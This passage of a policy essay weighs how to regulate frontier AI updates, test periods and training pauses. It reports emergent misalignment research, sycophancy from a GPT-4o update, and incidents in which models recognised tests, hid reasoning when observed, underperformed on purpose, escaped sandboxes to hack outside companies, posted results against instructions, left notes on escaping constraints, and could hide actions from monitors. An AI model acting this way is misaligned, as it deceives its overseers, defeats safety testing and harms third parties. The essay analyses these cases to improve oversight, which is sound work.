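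Some people who favour an international pause oppose companies stopping unilaterally. According to Mowshowitz, in *Scott Alexander’s Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused*, the blogger Scott Alexander worries that if safety-minded companies stop and no agreement follows, less careful ones will build the most powerful models. Mowshowitz replies that people need a very good reason to keep helping to build something that might kill everyone. *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, an essay by an Anthropic employee writing personally, supports the ability to hold back but warns that restraint could concentrate power. Restraint could also create the kind of overhang Wang warned about, with unused chips as well as unused ideas.

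A complete halt to capability research would leave little need for a separate limit on new frontier models while it lasted. But companies would still repair safeguards and add features to existing models, so somebody would have to decide which changes the pause allowed and what rule would apply after it ended. If Larkfield's researchers had spent two years collecting ideas on paper, its first new model might improve on the previous one by more than several ordinary generations combined, and would need an especially careful review.

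### Oversight of the developer as a whole

In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (2025), Dean Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan argued that regulation should apply to a company based on characteristics such as its spending on AI research, instead of the computing power used to train a particular model. Their best argument is that a company's practices affect all its models. Poor security can expose the weights of all of them, and careless internal use can cause harm before the company releases a model.

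This approach also works better when methods change. If companies learn to build dangerous models with less training, those models may fall below a threshold for training compute, but a rule based on the developer's size would still cover the large companies that build them. Such a rule could miss a small firm that makes a dangerous model cheaply, so a government might still want some rules that apply to models.

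Amodei's proposal for embedded evaluators would apply part of this idea. He compares them to bank supervisors, who work alongside a bank's staff. An evaluator at Larkfield could check whether the company records every update, tests it against the last reviewed version and acts on bad results. Such checks would suit even a constantly retrained product like Cursor's Composer.

Oversight of this kind might make a fixed limit on update frequency unnecessary, because a supervisor could tell a company to slow down when its staff were no longer keeping up. But a well-run company can still make a dangerous model, so the supervisor would need to know which updates required a separate assessment, and the company would need to know in advance to plan its releases. Mowshowitz also doubts that lawmakers could write a reporting requirement that would be hard for an uncooperative company to game. He notes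 that Anthropic itself wrote a separate framework to comply with California's law alongside its own safety policy.

### What would justify a slowdown

In *Should we "pace" AI self-improvement?*, Tim Fist and Saif Khan of the Institute for Progress, a think tank, do not choose between these methods. They break the case for pacing into three claims: companies are close to fully automating AI research, full automation would pose serious risks, and creating the option to slow down is a good way to address those risks. They take these claims seriously because more than 1,300 employees of American frontier companies signed a letter asking for that option. But they warn that slowing AI could delay new medicines and other large benefits.

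Given the uncertainty, they recommend preparing now through "low-regret" policies, which would do little harm if the risks were exaggerated. By this standard, an immediate pause is a poor first step because it would do considerable harm if automated research proved manageable. Measuring research computing, agreeing on a common capability test, and recording every consequential update would do far less. Under any of the four alternatives, a regulator would need the record of updates to find out whether a model had changed since its last assessment.

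## Whether a consequential update can be recognised in advance

Rules that exempt minor updates assume that someone can identify those updates before release. The evidence casts doubt on this, because small rounds of training have changed how models behave on unrelated subjects, and the usual tests have sometimes missed the change. An update that passes every test may therefore still be consequential, although a single bad result can be enough to show that it is.

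### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI expected its April 2025 update to GPT-4o to be fairly subtle, so it made no special announcement. Four days after the rollout began, it started withdrawing the update from every user. The company's two published accounts make this an unusually well-documented case of a developer misjudging an update's importance.

According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company makes each update to the model in ChatGPT by giving an existing base model a new round of training. This includes reinforcement learning, which uses several reward signals to score answers for qualities such as correctness, safety and whether users like them. Staff test many small adjustments separately, combine the promising ones into a single model, and evaluate that model for launch.

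The April update combined changes to the use of feedback, memory and newer data. One change added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI initially assessed that each change had looked beneficial alone, but that together they may have made the model sycophantic, meaning it told people what they wanted to hear. The changes weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

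Two changes to a model's training can each pass testing alone but together reward flattery over honesty. Suppose an honest answer scores 8 on the main signal and 4 on a signal based on users' approval, while a flattering answer scores 6 and 9. If either change alone makes approval count for 15% of the total, the honest answer wins by 7.4 to 6.45. With both changes, approval counts for 30%, and the flattering answer wins by 6.9 to 6.8.

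The combined model did well on OpenAI's automated tests, including those of behaviour, and in an A/B test, which compared ratings and usage from a small number of users trying the new version with those from other users. Failing OpenAI's safety tests could block a launch, but those tests focused on harm caused by malicious users. The company used its tests for hallucination and deception mainly to track progress. It had no launch test for sycophancy, although it had discussed the risk in GPT-4o for some time.

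Some expert testers noticed that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. None explicitly identified sycophancy, and some were more concerned about a change in tone and style. OpenAI weighed these impressions against good quantitative results and decided to launch the update.

The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday, OpenAI could see from early use and feedback that the model was not behaving as intended. Late that night it changed the system instructions, which quickly reduced much of the harm, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version. That took about 24 hours because the company wanted to avoid causing new faults.

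In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI first explained that it had put too much weight on short-term feedback. It promised to give more weight to long-term satisfaction and to let more users test changes before launch. In the fuller account, OpenAI added sycophancy tests to its launch process and said that problems with honesty, reliability or personality could now block a launch, even on the basis of testers' impressions. It concluded that "there's no such thing as a 'small' launch", and promised to announce even subtle updates along with their known limitations. It also planned an optional early trial for some updates.

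The new sycophancy test should help catch the next sycophantic model, but probably not a fault that nobody has thought to test for. Letting testers' doubts stop a launch is a more general improvement, although it is hard to know how reliable those doubts are. Testers may feel that something is slightly off about many updates that turn out to be fine, and OpenAI did not publish how often that happens. A developer could find out by recording testers' doubts before each launch and comparing them with what users later report.

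### Narrow training with broad effects

The GPT-4o update was at least meant to change the model's personality. Emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow task makes a model behave badly on unrelated subjects, is more surprising. Betley and colleagues reported it in 2025, after training GPT-4o on 6,000 coding requests answered with insecure code, and *Nature* published their study in January 2026. The trained model wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time, according to Nature Asia's *人工知能:整合性のとれていない大規模言語モデルはタスク間で悪影響を広げる可能性がある*. It also gave misaligned answers to about 20% of a selected set of unrelated questions, compared with 0% for the original model. Some answers proposed that AI should enslave humanity.

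Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) found the same effect outside code in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*. They generated 6,000 questions in each of eight subjects, including health, law and car maintenance, with correct, obviously wrong and subtly wrong answers. They trained a separate copy of GPT-4o on each set of answers and tested every copy on the same 44 questions. Wrong answers in any subject made the model broadly misaligned, while correct answers did not. After training on bad car advice, for example, the model answered a request for quick ways to make money by suggesting a bank robbery. Subtly wrong answers caused slightly more misalignment than obviously wrong ones, and they are harder to spot by skimming the training data.

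Wang and colleagues think this happens because of the characters a model learns to imitate during pretraining. Training on wrong answers strengthens a character who gives bad advice in general, because a model imitating that character is more likely to produce those answers. They tested this with a tool that separates a model's internal activity into patterns people can sometimes interpret. One pattern was especially active on quotations from morally dubious characters. Strengthening it made the original GPT-4o misbehave, and weakening it made the misaligned copies behave better.

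This pattern could provide an early warning. When Wang and colleagues mixed good and bad training data, mild misalignment appeared once 25% of the health answers, or 75% of the code, were bad. The pattern was noticeably more active with only 5% bad data, when the test questions still showed no misalignment. It was also more active in a model that had learned to cheat on programming tasks. That model scored 0% on the main misalignment test, yet it had become more deceptive and more likely to sabotage oversight. However, the researchers knew what kind of misbehaviour they were looking for when they identified the pattern, and a developer checking an ordinary update would not have that knowledge.

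The effect also occurs in fairly large open models. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) describes training a 70-billion-parameter Llama model on risky financial advice, which raised its rate of misaligned answers from zero to 40.7%. But these experiments use deliberately bad data, often written by another model. They show that a small update can have very broad effects, but provide little evidence of how often ordinary updates have such effects.

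Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *An Emergent Mirage*, question how robust the results are. They trained a 14-billion-parameter model alternately on bad and good financial advice. At first, about 40 good examples seemed to remove the misalignment and protect the model against further bad training. But the good answers were much longer than the bad ones, and when the researchers made the lengths similar, training on bad advice made the model misaligned again. They did reproduce emergent misalignment, so their results aren't a reason for developers to ignore it. But the results suggest that its size depends on details as superficial as the length of an answer, which makes it hard to predict from somebody else's experiment.

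### Harmless data, harmful results

*Aligned Data Can Induce Misalignment via Context Confusion* (Bakman, Yaldiz and colleagues, 2026) shows why developers can't prevent all this just by removing bad examples before training. The researchers trained four small open models on good answers in one setting, then asked them questions in another setting where the same behaviour would be wrong. For instance, selecting animals by sex is normal in farming, but selecting job applicants by sex is discrimination. Each training set had about 1,000 examples, and the researchers removed the few that an AI judge considered misaligned.

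| Subject of the training | Subject of the test | Misaligned answers before | Misaligned answers after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Animal breeding and farming | Gender equality among people | 0.6–3.4% | 29.2–51.1% |
| Keeping and sharing research data | Users' privacy | 0.2–2.4% | 11.9–31.2% |
| Descriptions of risky acts by animals or soldiers | People's physical safety | 6.3–25.8% | 17.0–31.4% |
| Any of the three | Three general alignment tests | 0–3.4% | 0–6.2% |

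The ranges cover the four models. The last row matters most for a review, because a developer that ran only the general tests would have seen little change in a model that gave discriminatory advice up to half the time. Adding general safety examples to the training data did not reliably prevent this, even when they outnumbered the original examples four to one. Adding examples from the affected subject did, but the developer has to know which subject that is.

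Bakman and colleagues also offer an explanation that could help reviewers find this kind of change. Before training, the models already had similar internal representations of the farming and workplace questions, probably because the questions had a similar structure, so training that affected one set also affected the other. A reviewer could look for questions that a model represents much like the new training data, then check whether the trained behaviour would be wrong there. This would be a better use of a day's testing than repeating the same general tests, though nobody has shown that it works on a frontier model.

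Other evidence suggests that some effects are predictable. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, found that a model's internal activity on a test question, recorded before narrow training, could predict how well aligned its answer would be afterwards. A developer might use this to decide which of its existing questions to watch, but not to find questions that nobody had thought of.

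### Stability for people who build on a model

An update can also cause trouble for a customer without making the model dangerous or lowering its average performance. *Proportional oversight for AI model updates can boost AI adoption* describes a hypothetical mental health company whose assistant starts echoing patients' wishes instead of clinical guidance after a routine update to the underlying model. The company has to withdraw its product even though it changed nothing itself.

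The best-known early attempt to measure such changes is *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?*, which Lingjiao Chen, Matei Zaharia and James Zou published in July 2023. They compared the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Their most widely reported result was that GPT-4's accuracy at recognising prime numbers fell from 97.6% to 2.4%. The share of its code that ran without editing fell from 52% to 10%.

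Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor pointed out that every number in the first test was prime. When they tried composite numbers, the March version almost always answered "prime" and the June version almost always answered "composite". Neither version was much good at the task, so the apparent collapse in ability was a change in which answer the model usually gave. The code result was also misleading, because the June version put formatting marks around its code that stopped it from running directly, and the test did not check whether the code inside was correct. Chen, Zaharia and Zou later added composite numbers and still reported a fall in accuracy, from 84% to 51%.

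The criticism is relevant to whether GPT-4 got worse, but it matters less to a customer whose program ran the code automatically, because that program stopped working whether or not the model had lost any ability.

Later researchers have studied "negative flips", which are individual tasks that an old version solved and a new one fails. Suppose Larkfield's old model solves 800 of 1,000 test tasks and its new one solves 850. The new model may solve 110 tasks that the old one failed and fail 60 that the old one solved. A customer whose product depends on those 60 is worse off, although the overall score has risen by five percentage points.

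*MUSCLE* (Echterhoff and colleagues at Apple, 2024) found that replacing a base model with a newer one caused negative flips, cases the old model got right and the new one got wrong, even when the training for the customer's task stayed the same. Extra training that encouraged the new model to keep the old one's correct answers reduced negative flips by up to 40% in a move from Llama 1 to Llama 2, so most of them remained even in the best case.

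Customers can protect themselves for a while by using a fixed version, sometimes called a snapshot, which keeps the same weights under the same name until the developer retires it. Developers can redirect other model names to a newer model, as Google did with Gemini 3.7 Flash. A fixed version lets customers test a replacement and switch when they are ready. It also stops one faulty update from reaching every business at once. In 2024, a faulty update to CrowdStrike's security software crashed 8.5 million computers.

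The protection lasts until the retirement date. Claude Opus 4, for example, was retired in June 2026, about 13 months after the date in its identifier. In that time, a customer could have skipped at least four later Opus versions and tested only one replacement, but would then have had to adapt to all the changes at once. Two months' notice is probably enough for a small company with an automated test suite, but it is much tighter for a hospital that needs doctors to check hundreds of answers.

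Even before that date, a fixed version can behave differently if the developer changes the safety filters or tools around the model while leaving its weights alone. The weights also keep their old faults, so if Larkfield discovers that a fixed version gives dangerous advice, the customers who value stability most will be the last to get the repair. Most people who use a chat app cannot choose a fixed version. An old version may be most useful to reviewers as a standard for comparison, which is a good reason to keep the last reviewed model running internally after customers lose access to it.

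### Four ways to measure an update

The simplest measure of an update's importance is the computation used to train it. This is useful for new base models, since a much larger training run often produces a more capable model. But it is nearly useless for an experiment like Betley's, which adds too little computation to set off any plausible compute trigger. If the 6,000 examples average 500 tokens each, one pass through them covers 3 million tokens. For a model pretrained on 15 trillion tokens, that adds about one five-millionth to the training computation.

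A regulator could instead measure how far the weights have moved. If θ is the list of old weights and θ′ the list of new ones, the usual distance is

*d* = √(Σ(θ′ᵢ − θᵢ)²)

The measure is easy to compute and would reveal a secret replacement of the whole model, but it treats every weight as equally important. Wang and colleagues describe an experiment in which Turner and colleagues produced emergent misalignment by adding the smallest kind of adapter, a set of extra trained weights, to one of a model's many grids of weights. For a grid with 5,000 rows and 14,000 columns, that adapter needs only 19,000 learned numbers, while the whole model may have 14 billion weights.

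The distance that weights move can also overstate how much a model has changed. If a developer reorders the units inside a layer and rearranges the connected weights to match, the weights may move a long way while the model gives exactly the same answers. More elaborate measurements of weights have had mixed results. Earlier work had linked a sudden turn in the direction of the adapter's weights to the start of misalignment, but Rao and colleagues found that this turn did not consistently coincide with bad behaviour.

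Benchmark scores are closer to what people care about, since they measure what a model can do. A large rise on a test of weapons knowledge is a strong reason for a review. But a small change in the average score may hide many gains and losses, as with Larkfield's 60 lost tasks. The GPT-4o update shows a more serious weakness in this measure, because OpenAI's scores looked good while the model was becoming sycophantic.

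The most informative of the four is to give the old and new versions the same set of prompts and compare their behaviour. Because a model's answers vary by chance, each version should answer every prompt several times. The reviewer should also look at each kind of behaviour separately instead of at one total. Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, built a test of this sort with 3,202 items covering eight behaviours, including deception, discrimination and sycophancy. They left out items on the same subject as the training, and compared most of the models with others trained on the same prompts but with good answers.

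Across eight open models and 13 training sets, Domingues and colleagues found that models with almost the same overall rate of misalignment could misbehave in very different ways. A single threshold on that rate would not distinguish a model that had become deceptive from one that had become abusive. The researchers trained each combination of model and training set only once, so some of the differences may be due to chance. Still, separate scores for each kind of misbehaviour would give a reviewer a much better idea of what to investigate.

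This fourth measure misses changes in behaviour outside the fixed set of questions. It would miss the effect of the farming data in Bakman and colleagues' experiment, for example, if the set contained no questions about equality between men and women. A larger set will miss less, but a developer that uses the same questions for years may start to choose training methods that do well on them. Domingues and colleagues also cite work in which attempts to remove emergent misalignment hid it instead, so that the model passed standard tests and misbehaved only in particular contexts.

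A workable rule could let any of the four measures trigger a review but none rule one out. Every update to the weights would at least be compared directly with the last reviewed model, using a fixed set of prompts to make results comparable over time and a new set chosen based on the new training data. Updates that passed would still be released in stages, with the old version ready to be restored. Some consequential updates would get through, but probably fewer than under a rule based only on how much computation the developer had used.

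### What a provable bound can guarantee

Testing cannot cover every possible update, so some researchers have tried to prove in advance that a whole range of updates is safe. In *Provably Safe Model Updates*, Elmecker-Plakolm, Fasterling and colleagues (2025) calculate a region around a model's current weights where every setting of the weights keeps at least a chosen level of performance on an earlier task. The developer can then train on any data by any method. If training moves the weights outside the region, the developer moves them back to the nearest point inside it.

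For example, suppose a filter scores a harmful message by multiplying two features, worth 2 and 1, by weights that both equal 1, and adding the results. The score is 3, and it must stay at 2 or above. If each weight may move by up to *a*, the lowest possible score is 2(1 − *a*) + (1 − *a*) = 3 − 3*a*, so *a* can be at most one third. If further training would change the weights to 0.3 and 1.2, the score would fall to 1.8. The method raises the first weight to 0.67, its lower limit, and leaves the second alone, which gives a score of about 2.5.

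This deals with small updates that add up, because the guarantee holds however many the developer makes, as long as the final weights are still inside the region. The guarantee does not cover how well the updated model performs its new task, however, and a region that is too small prevents useful training.

The real method guarantees average accuracy over many examples. Since the developer can check only a sample, it must subtract a margin for chance from the measured result. For a measure between 0 and 1, such as accuracy, the margin is √(ln(1/β) ÷ 2*N*), where *N* is the number of examples and β is the accepted chance of being wrong. With 1,000 examples and a 5% chance, the margin is 3.9 percentage points. The examples must also be a random sample of the cases the guarantee is meant to cover. Accuracy on ordinary messages does not guarantee accuracy on messages an attacker has designed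 to fool the filter.

Depth is the main obstacle to using this method on large models, because possible changes multiply from layer to layer. In a chain of 50 layers that each multiply their input by a weight of about 1, letting every weight move by 10% could leave the final output anywhere from about 0.005 to 117 times its original value. To keep the output within 10%, each weight could move by only about 0.2%. The problem is worse in real networks, because the method's quick calculation can combine worst cases that could never occur together. Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues warn that the early layers of a deep network may become effectively frozen.

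The experiments were therefore small. One used a network with two small image-processing layers and a final layer to recognise handwritten digits. Another used a standard image classifier but changed only its last layer after the first task. The language experiments left commercial models unchanged and trained a single layer on the numerical summaries of text they produce, either to recognise hate speech or to judge whether a review was positive. The method gave useful guarantees in these cases, often with little loss of performance on the new task.

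Nobody could use these results to certify a round of further training on a frontier model, which may change billions of weights across many layers. The method also needs a property that a computer can score, and there is no accepted formula for "does not flatter people" or "does not deceive its developer". The method could be practical much sooner for a small safety filter that sits on top of an unchanged model. A developer could then retrain the filter every day and know that its accuracy on a specified kind of harmful request would stay above a fixed minimum.

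## Whether longer testing finds more, and what delay costs

Since nobody can yet prove that an update to a whole frontier model is safe, developers depend on tests, which take time. A compulsory wait is worthwhile only if people use it to find or repair faults. Experience in 2025 and 2026 suggests that extra time helps with some faults, especially when skilled people or large numbers of AI agents spend it looking for them. It helps much less when a model can detect that it is being tested.

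### How long developers test

OpenAI had cut its safety testing from months to days by April 2025, according to a Financial Times report summarised in *OpenAI slashes time given to safety testing as it races to innovate* (Chivers, 2025). GPT-4, released in 2023, had six months of testing. Testers of o3, a newer reasoning model, had days, according to The Decoder's *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development*. City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push* reports that some testing periods were shorter than a week.

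The people who spoke to the newspaper also criticised how OpenAI used its testing time. A thorough test of whether a model can help with biological weapons includes fine-tuning it on relevant material, since someone who stole the weights could do the same. OpenAI had reportedly done this only with older, less capable models. It also tested checkpoints that it later changed before release, which a former technical employee called bad practice.

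OpenAI replied that automated tests had made the work more efficient and that the checkpoints were nearly identical to the final models. This answer is partly reasonable, because a computer can run in an hour a set of questions that would take people weeks. But later that month, the GPT-4o update passed OpenAI's automated tests and then turned out to flatter users.

The comparison between six months and a few days is also weak because it measures time, not results. Some of GPT-4's six months probably went into inventing tests that OpenAI could reuse for later models. The date on which testers found each serious fault would show what a one-week test of GPT-4 would have missed.

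The testing periods governments have set since then are much shorter than six months. The European Code of Practice treats at least 20 business days as appropriate for most evaluations. In the United States, an executive order of June 2026 provides for a federal review of up to 30 days before a developer gives a powerful new model to trusted partners, according to the Internet Governance Project (2026). Agencies use a classified benchmarking process to decide which models qualify, and developers take part voluntarily. Both figures look like compromises between thoroughness and speed, and neither is evidence of how long testers need.

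### Faults that take time to appear

More chips can speed up the search for rare faults, but they help much less with faults that take a long time to appear. Suppose Larkfield's new model has a fault that appears once in 10,000 attempts. With enough chips, Larkfield could run 100,000 attempts overnight and expect to see the fault about ten times. If another fault appears only after the model has worked on one project for three weeks, each attempt will still take three weeks.

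Memory is an intermediate case. Larkfield could give a model two months of invented conversations in an afternoon and see what it does with its saved notes. But the invented users might never say the things that would cause a problem in real use.

Transformer reports that in 2026 an unreleased model that OpenAI staff were using internally hacked its way onto the internet and posted its benchmark results on GitHub, a public site for sharing code. It had been told to keep the results private. It seems to be the same model, trained for long tasks, whose failures OpenAI's earlier evaluations had missed. The public learned of the incident at least ten weeks after it happened.

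Transformer also cites a Reuters report that an internal OpenAI model left notes, apparently for future versions of itself, on how agents could escape the company's constraints. A test that starts each task with an empty memory and no shared files would be unlikely to reveal this behavior.

These cases support only some kinds of wait. At least the first fault emerged because people used the model for real work. Under Wang's proposed rule, which allows only safety testing during the wait, staff could not have used the model that way and might have discovered the fault only when the wait ended. Limited, closely monitored use would probably reveal more than an equally long period of ordinary testing, though it would also expose the company to more risk.

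With more time, testers can also correct a mistaken first judgment. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes how the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested ChatGPT Agent, a product that can operate a computer for its user. The testers found two security flaws and at first thought that OpenAI's other protections would prevent attackers from exploiting them. On further analysis, they combined the flaws with an agent hijacking attack, which tricks an agent into following an attacker's instructions. The combined attack worked about half the time and could have let an attacker control the computers the agent was using and impersonate the user on websites where the user had logged in.

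If the team had been required to report the flaws on the day it found them, it would have called them harmless. But the team had early access to the product and apparently still found the flaws only after release. This case is a good example of why testers need time to think, though one example is not enough to tell whether they need two weeks or two months.

### When a model recognises a test

GPT-6 Astra recognised about half of its tests. This greatly affects the value of waiting for more testing, but the effect depends on which tests it recognised.

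Suppose Larkfield's model misbehaves in 1% of the tests it does not recognise as tests and in none of the others. If it never recognised a test, Larkfield would need about 300 tests to have a 95% chance of seeing it misbehave at least once. If it recognised a random half, Larkfield would need about 600, which a longer testing period would allow.

Now suppose the model recognises all the tests that take place in Larkfield's simulated office, but none of the tests built from real customers' files. Another year of tests in the simulated office would reveal nothing. An overall recognition rate of 50% fits both this case and the previous one, so evaluators should report the rate separately for each kind of test. A developer could then use its extra time to make the most recognisable tests more realistic.

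Astra also wrote less of its reasoning when told that someone was reading. OpenAI now tests for this kind of problem. Its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) defines monitorability as how reliably monitors can detect mistakes or unsafe behaviour from a model's reasoning and actions, and says the company measures it during training and before deployment. These measurements should show a developer when to stop relying on a model's reasoning, though they don't make that reasoning more informative.

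Models can also hide their abilities. Rodriguez (2026) points out that researchers have caught models deliberately doing badly on tests after the models worked out that a high score would prevent their deployment. Repeating the same test would not correct this, and a model that consistently underperformed could stay below a capability threshold for as long as testing lasted. Fine-tuning the model on the tested task can sometimes bring out the hidden ability, so it's unfortunate that OpenAI was reportedly doing less of this fine-tuning in 2025.

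Some results are still useful when a model detects that it is being tested. If it misbehaves anyway, the developer has very good evidence of a fault.

### Harm done during tests

Testing can endanger outsiders. In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, during a test of their hacking ability. Transformer reports that the test used GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased model, both without their usual guardrails. The models escaped from an isolated environment and got into a Hugging Face database while trying to get the test's answers.

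KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* lists similar incidents that other developers soon reported. Anthropic reviewed 141,000 evaluation runs and found that Claude had hacked three organisations. Meta disclosed that its Muse model had hacked another company after a misconfigured test gave it internet access. In September, Google reported that Gemini had broken into three companies during a test in May, in one case by guessing passwords.

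Developers have good reason to remove safeguards for some tests, because they need to know what a thief could do with the model. A longer testing period can therefore involve more runs of the model in its most dangerous form. A law that requires 60 days of testing should also require the developer to secure the test environment first, because otherwise the law could increase the chance of the kind of accident it is meant to prevent.

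### What the pauses and holds of 2026 achieved

OpenAI first paused training in response to the Hugging Face breach and to early evidence that Astra might have "Critical" hacking abilities, the highest level in its safety framework. It stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release, and kept its largest planned training run on hold for longer, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026).

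The company used the time to isolate untrusted code more strictly, restrict network access, remove shared services that might be vulnerable, and extend its monitoring to more of the work in which models use tools. The new system is meant to raise an alert within 30 minutes of a concern. When the alert concerns a likely violation of a critical security boundary, staff are supposed to stop the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. Even if the company meets both targets, a model could act for about an hour after the first sign of trouble.

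These repairs did not prevent another escape. In September a research model used a configuration error to get limited internet access and reached an outside chatbot. OpenAI paused training of its most capable models again, this time for 11 days, and resumed on 1 October, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*.

Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks* reports that OpenAI had teams of AI agents attack the few internet connections it had kept in its training environments for purposes such as logging and authentication. The agents found vulnerabilities in almost all of these services, as well as ways to communicate with agents that were supposed to be isolated from them. OpenAI fixed the flaws, tightened the network restrictions and decided to train its frontier models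 without live internet access.

The search also made other companies' software safer. One of the flaws was in Brotli, a data compression tool that much of the web uses. Its developers had corrected the mistake in their source code in February, before anyone knew it was a security risk, but had not released a new version. They released one after OpenAI told them about the flaw, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

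This is the best evidence from 2026 that a deliberate search finds faults that a developer has missed. It is weaker evidence for any particular waiting period, because OpenAI used a vast amount of computing power on the attacks. A company that waited 11 days and ran its usual tests would probably have found much less, while one with more agents might have needed only a week. A rule that sets only the length of the wait doesn't address how much computing power goes into the search, which seems to have mattered most.

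Outsiders still cannot tell whether the repairs are adequate. In October, METR and Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how to control untrustworthy AI, reported that their pilot review earlier in the year had found several further vulnerabilities in OpenAI's internal system. Agents could have used one of them to hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. According to The Straits Times, OpenAI told the reviewers it had patched every vulnerability that affected its production safeguards, but they had not verified this.

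Less is known about GPT-6.1 Astra. OpenAI halted its rollout on 28 September, during the second training pause, after its researchers raised safety concerns. The company said it had to balance the model's capability against unauthorised behaviour, according to KTVU. On 18 November it cited Astra as an example of a model it holds back when it needs more time to meet its standards. Outsiders cannot judge from that explanation how often the model exceeded its instructions, or whether it improved in the following weeks.

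Fortune (2026) reports that Anthropic also stopped training unreleased models for several weeks over the summer after two incidents, including one in which Claude Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions during a test by Britain's AI Security Institute. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) reports that the company moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work, and that each team had to meet security criteria before returning to its old job. This is better than a fixed date because each team can return as soon as it meets the criteria, but not before.

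Anthropic's later hold on general releases works in a similar way. Amodei wrote that the company had paused them until it could improve its misuse classifiers, because "they were not yet at the standard that we believe more capable models require". The hold will end when the classifiers are good enough. Anthropic's six-week delay applies to pretraining, as Scripps News makes clear, although Johnson (2026), who quotes the same passage in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, treats it as a delay to release.

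Here the company had found a specific weakness and knew what to repair, so the delay is easy to justify. Anthropic also limited the internal use of one frontier model while it continued testing and strengthened its monitoring. But outsiders would need to know the required standard and the classifiers' scores against it to judge whether the company ended either restriction too soon.

### What delay costs

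Delay most obviously harms a developer by giving rivals time to catch up or pull ahead. Amodei called Anthropic's six-week pretraining delay "substantial" because American AI companies are rarely more than a few months apart, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. A six-week delay would use up nearly half of a three-month lead. He also said American companies are rarely more than six to 12 months ahead of Chinese models.

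Each day of delay may set a company back further as AI does more of the research. Rodriguez argues that a company pausing for a month today falls about a month behind, but a rival that had fully automated AI research might do several months' worth of today's work in that time.

Safety work also uses resources while the models are running. OpenAI estimated that its expanded monitoring added about 20% to the computing power used to run the monitored models. It told reporters that the stricter security had caused significant costs and delays. Outlook Business' *OpenAI Tightens AI Testing After Rogue Agent Hacking Incidents* quotes Mia Glaese, OpenAI's head of research, as saying the company would meet higher standards even when this affected the pace of its internal development.

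Investors did not obviously punish Anthropic for its delay. Its shares rose 15.9% on the day of the announcement, WPXI reports. But the company had been public for only 11 days, and many other things affect a share price, so the rise does not show that the delay cost the company little.

A company's losses from a delay also differ from the public's. If Larkfield delays a model and its customers buy an equally good and safe one from a competitor, Larkfield loses revenue but the public loses very little. The public loses more when a delay postpones a useful medical tool or an urgent fix for a known fault in the older model people are still using.

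### Calculating the best wait

A simple calculation shows how these costs and benefits fit together. Let *F* be the expected harm from undiscovered faults if Larkfield releases its model on day 0. Suppose testing and repair reduce this harm to *F*e^(−*t*/τ) after *t* days, where τ (tau) measures how slowly testers find faults. When τ is 20 days, about 37% of the original harm remains after 20 days and 14% after 40. If each day of delay costs *c*, the total cost of waiting *t* days is

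*F*e^(−*t*/τ) + *ct*

Larkfield should keep testing while another day prevents more harm than it costs. The two are equal when (*F*/τ)e^(−*t*/τ) = *c*, so the best wait is

*t* = τ ln(*F*/(*c*τ))

If *c*τ is at least *F*, the first day of waiting costs at least as much as it saves, so the best wait is zero. The table uses *F* = 100 and τ = 20 days. The last four columns show the total cost of fixed waits, including the 14 days in Anthropic's trial and the 60 and 90 days in Amodei's proposal.

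| Cost of delay per day | Best wait | No wait | 14 days | 60 days | 90 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 64 days | 100 | 52 | 17 | 19 |
| 1 | 32 days | 100 | 64 | 65 | 91 |
| 2 | 18 days | 100 | 78 | 125 | 181 |
| 5 | None | 100 | 120 | 305 | 451 |

The table shows how much the value of waiting depends on the cost of delay. At a cost of 1 a day, waits of 14 and 60 days are almost equally good, but at 2 a day, the 60-day wait is worse than no wait. All the numbers are invented, so the table cannot show whether 14 or 60 days is right for a real model.

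The best wait is longer for more dangerous models, but it grows more slowly than the danger. If *F* is ten times as large, the best wait increases by τ ln 10, or 46 days. At a delay cost of 1, it rises from 32 days to 78.

As τ increases, the best wait first rises and then falls. With *F* = 100 and *c* = 1, it is 15 days when τ is 5, because testers quickly find most of what they will find. It is 32 days when τ is 20 and 31 days when τ is 60. When τ reaches 100, it is zero, because testing is too slow to justify any delay. Someone who thinks tests reveal almost nothing therefore has no reason to support a long testing period, although they may have a good reason to oppose the release.

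The calculation leaves out faults that no test reveals. If these account for half of the original harm of 100, testing can reduce only the other 50, and at a delay cost of 1 the best wait falls from 32 days to 18. The model is then more dangerous than in the first calculation, but waiting is less useful. Limiting who can use the model, or not releasing it, would address this danger better than more of the same tests.

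It also leaves out harm from the tests themselves. If each day of testing caused an expected harm of 1 to outsiders, the cost of delay would in effect rise from 1 to 2, and the best wait would again be 18 days. But a delay can also reduce harm without revealing anything about the model. If a new model is very good at hacking, for example, other companies can use the time to repair their software.

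The calculation also leaves out how the harm and the cost of delay are divided. Suppose Larkfield bears the whole cost of delay but only a fifth of the harm, because the rest falls on other people. Then *F* is 20 for Larkfield, and at a delay cost of 1 its best wait is zero, although 32 days would be best for everyone together. This is a strong argument for letting somebody other than the developer set the minimum wait.

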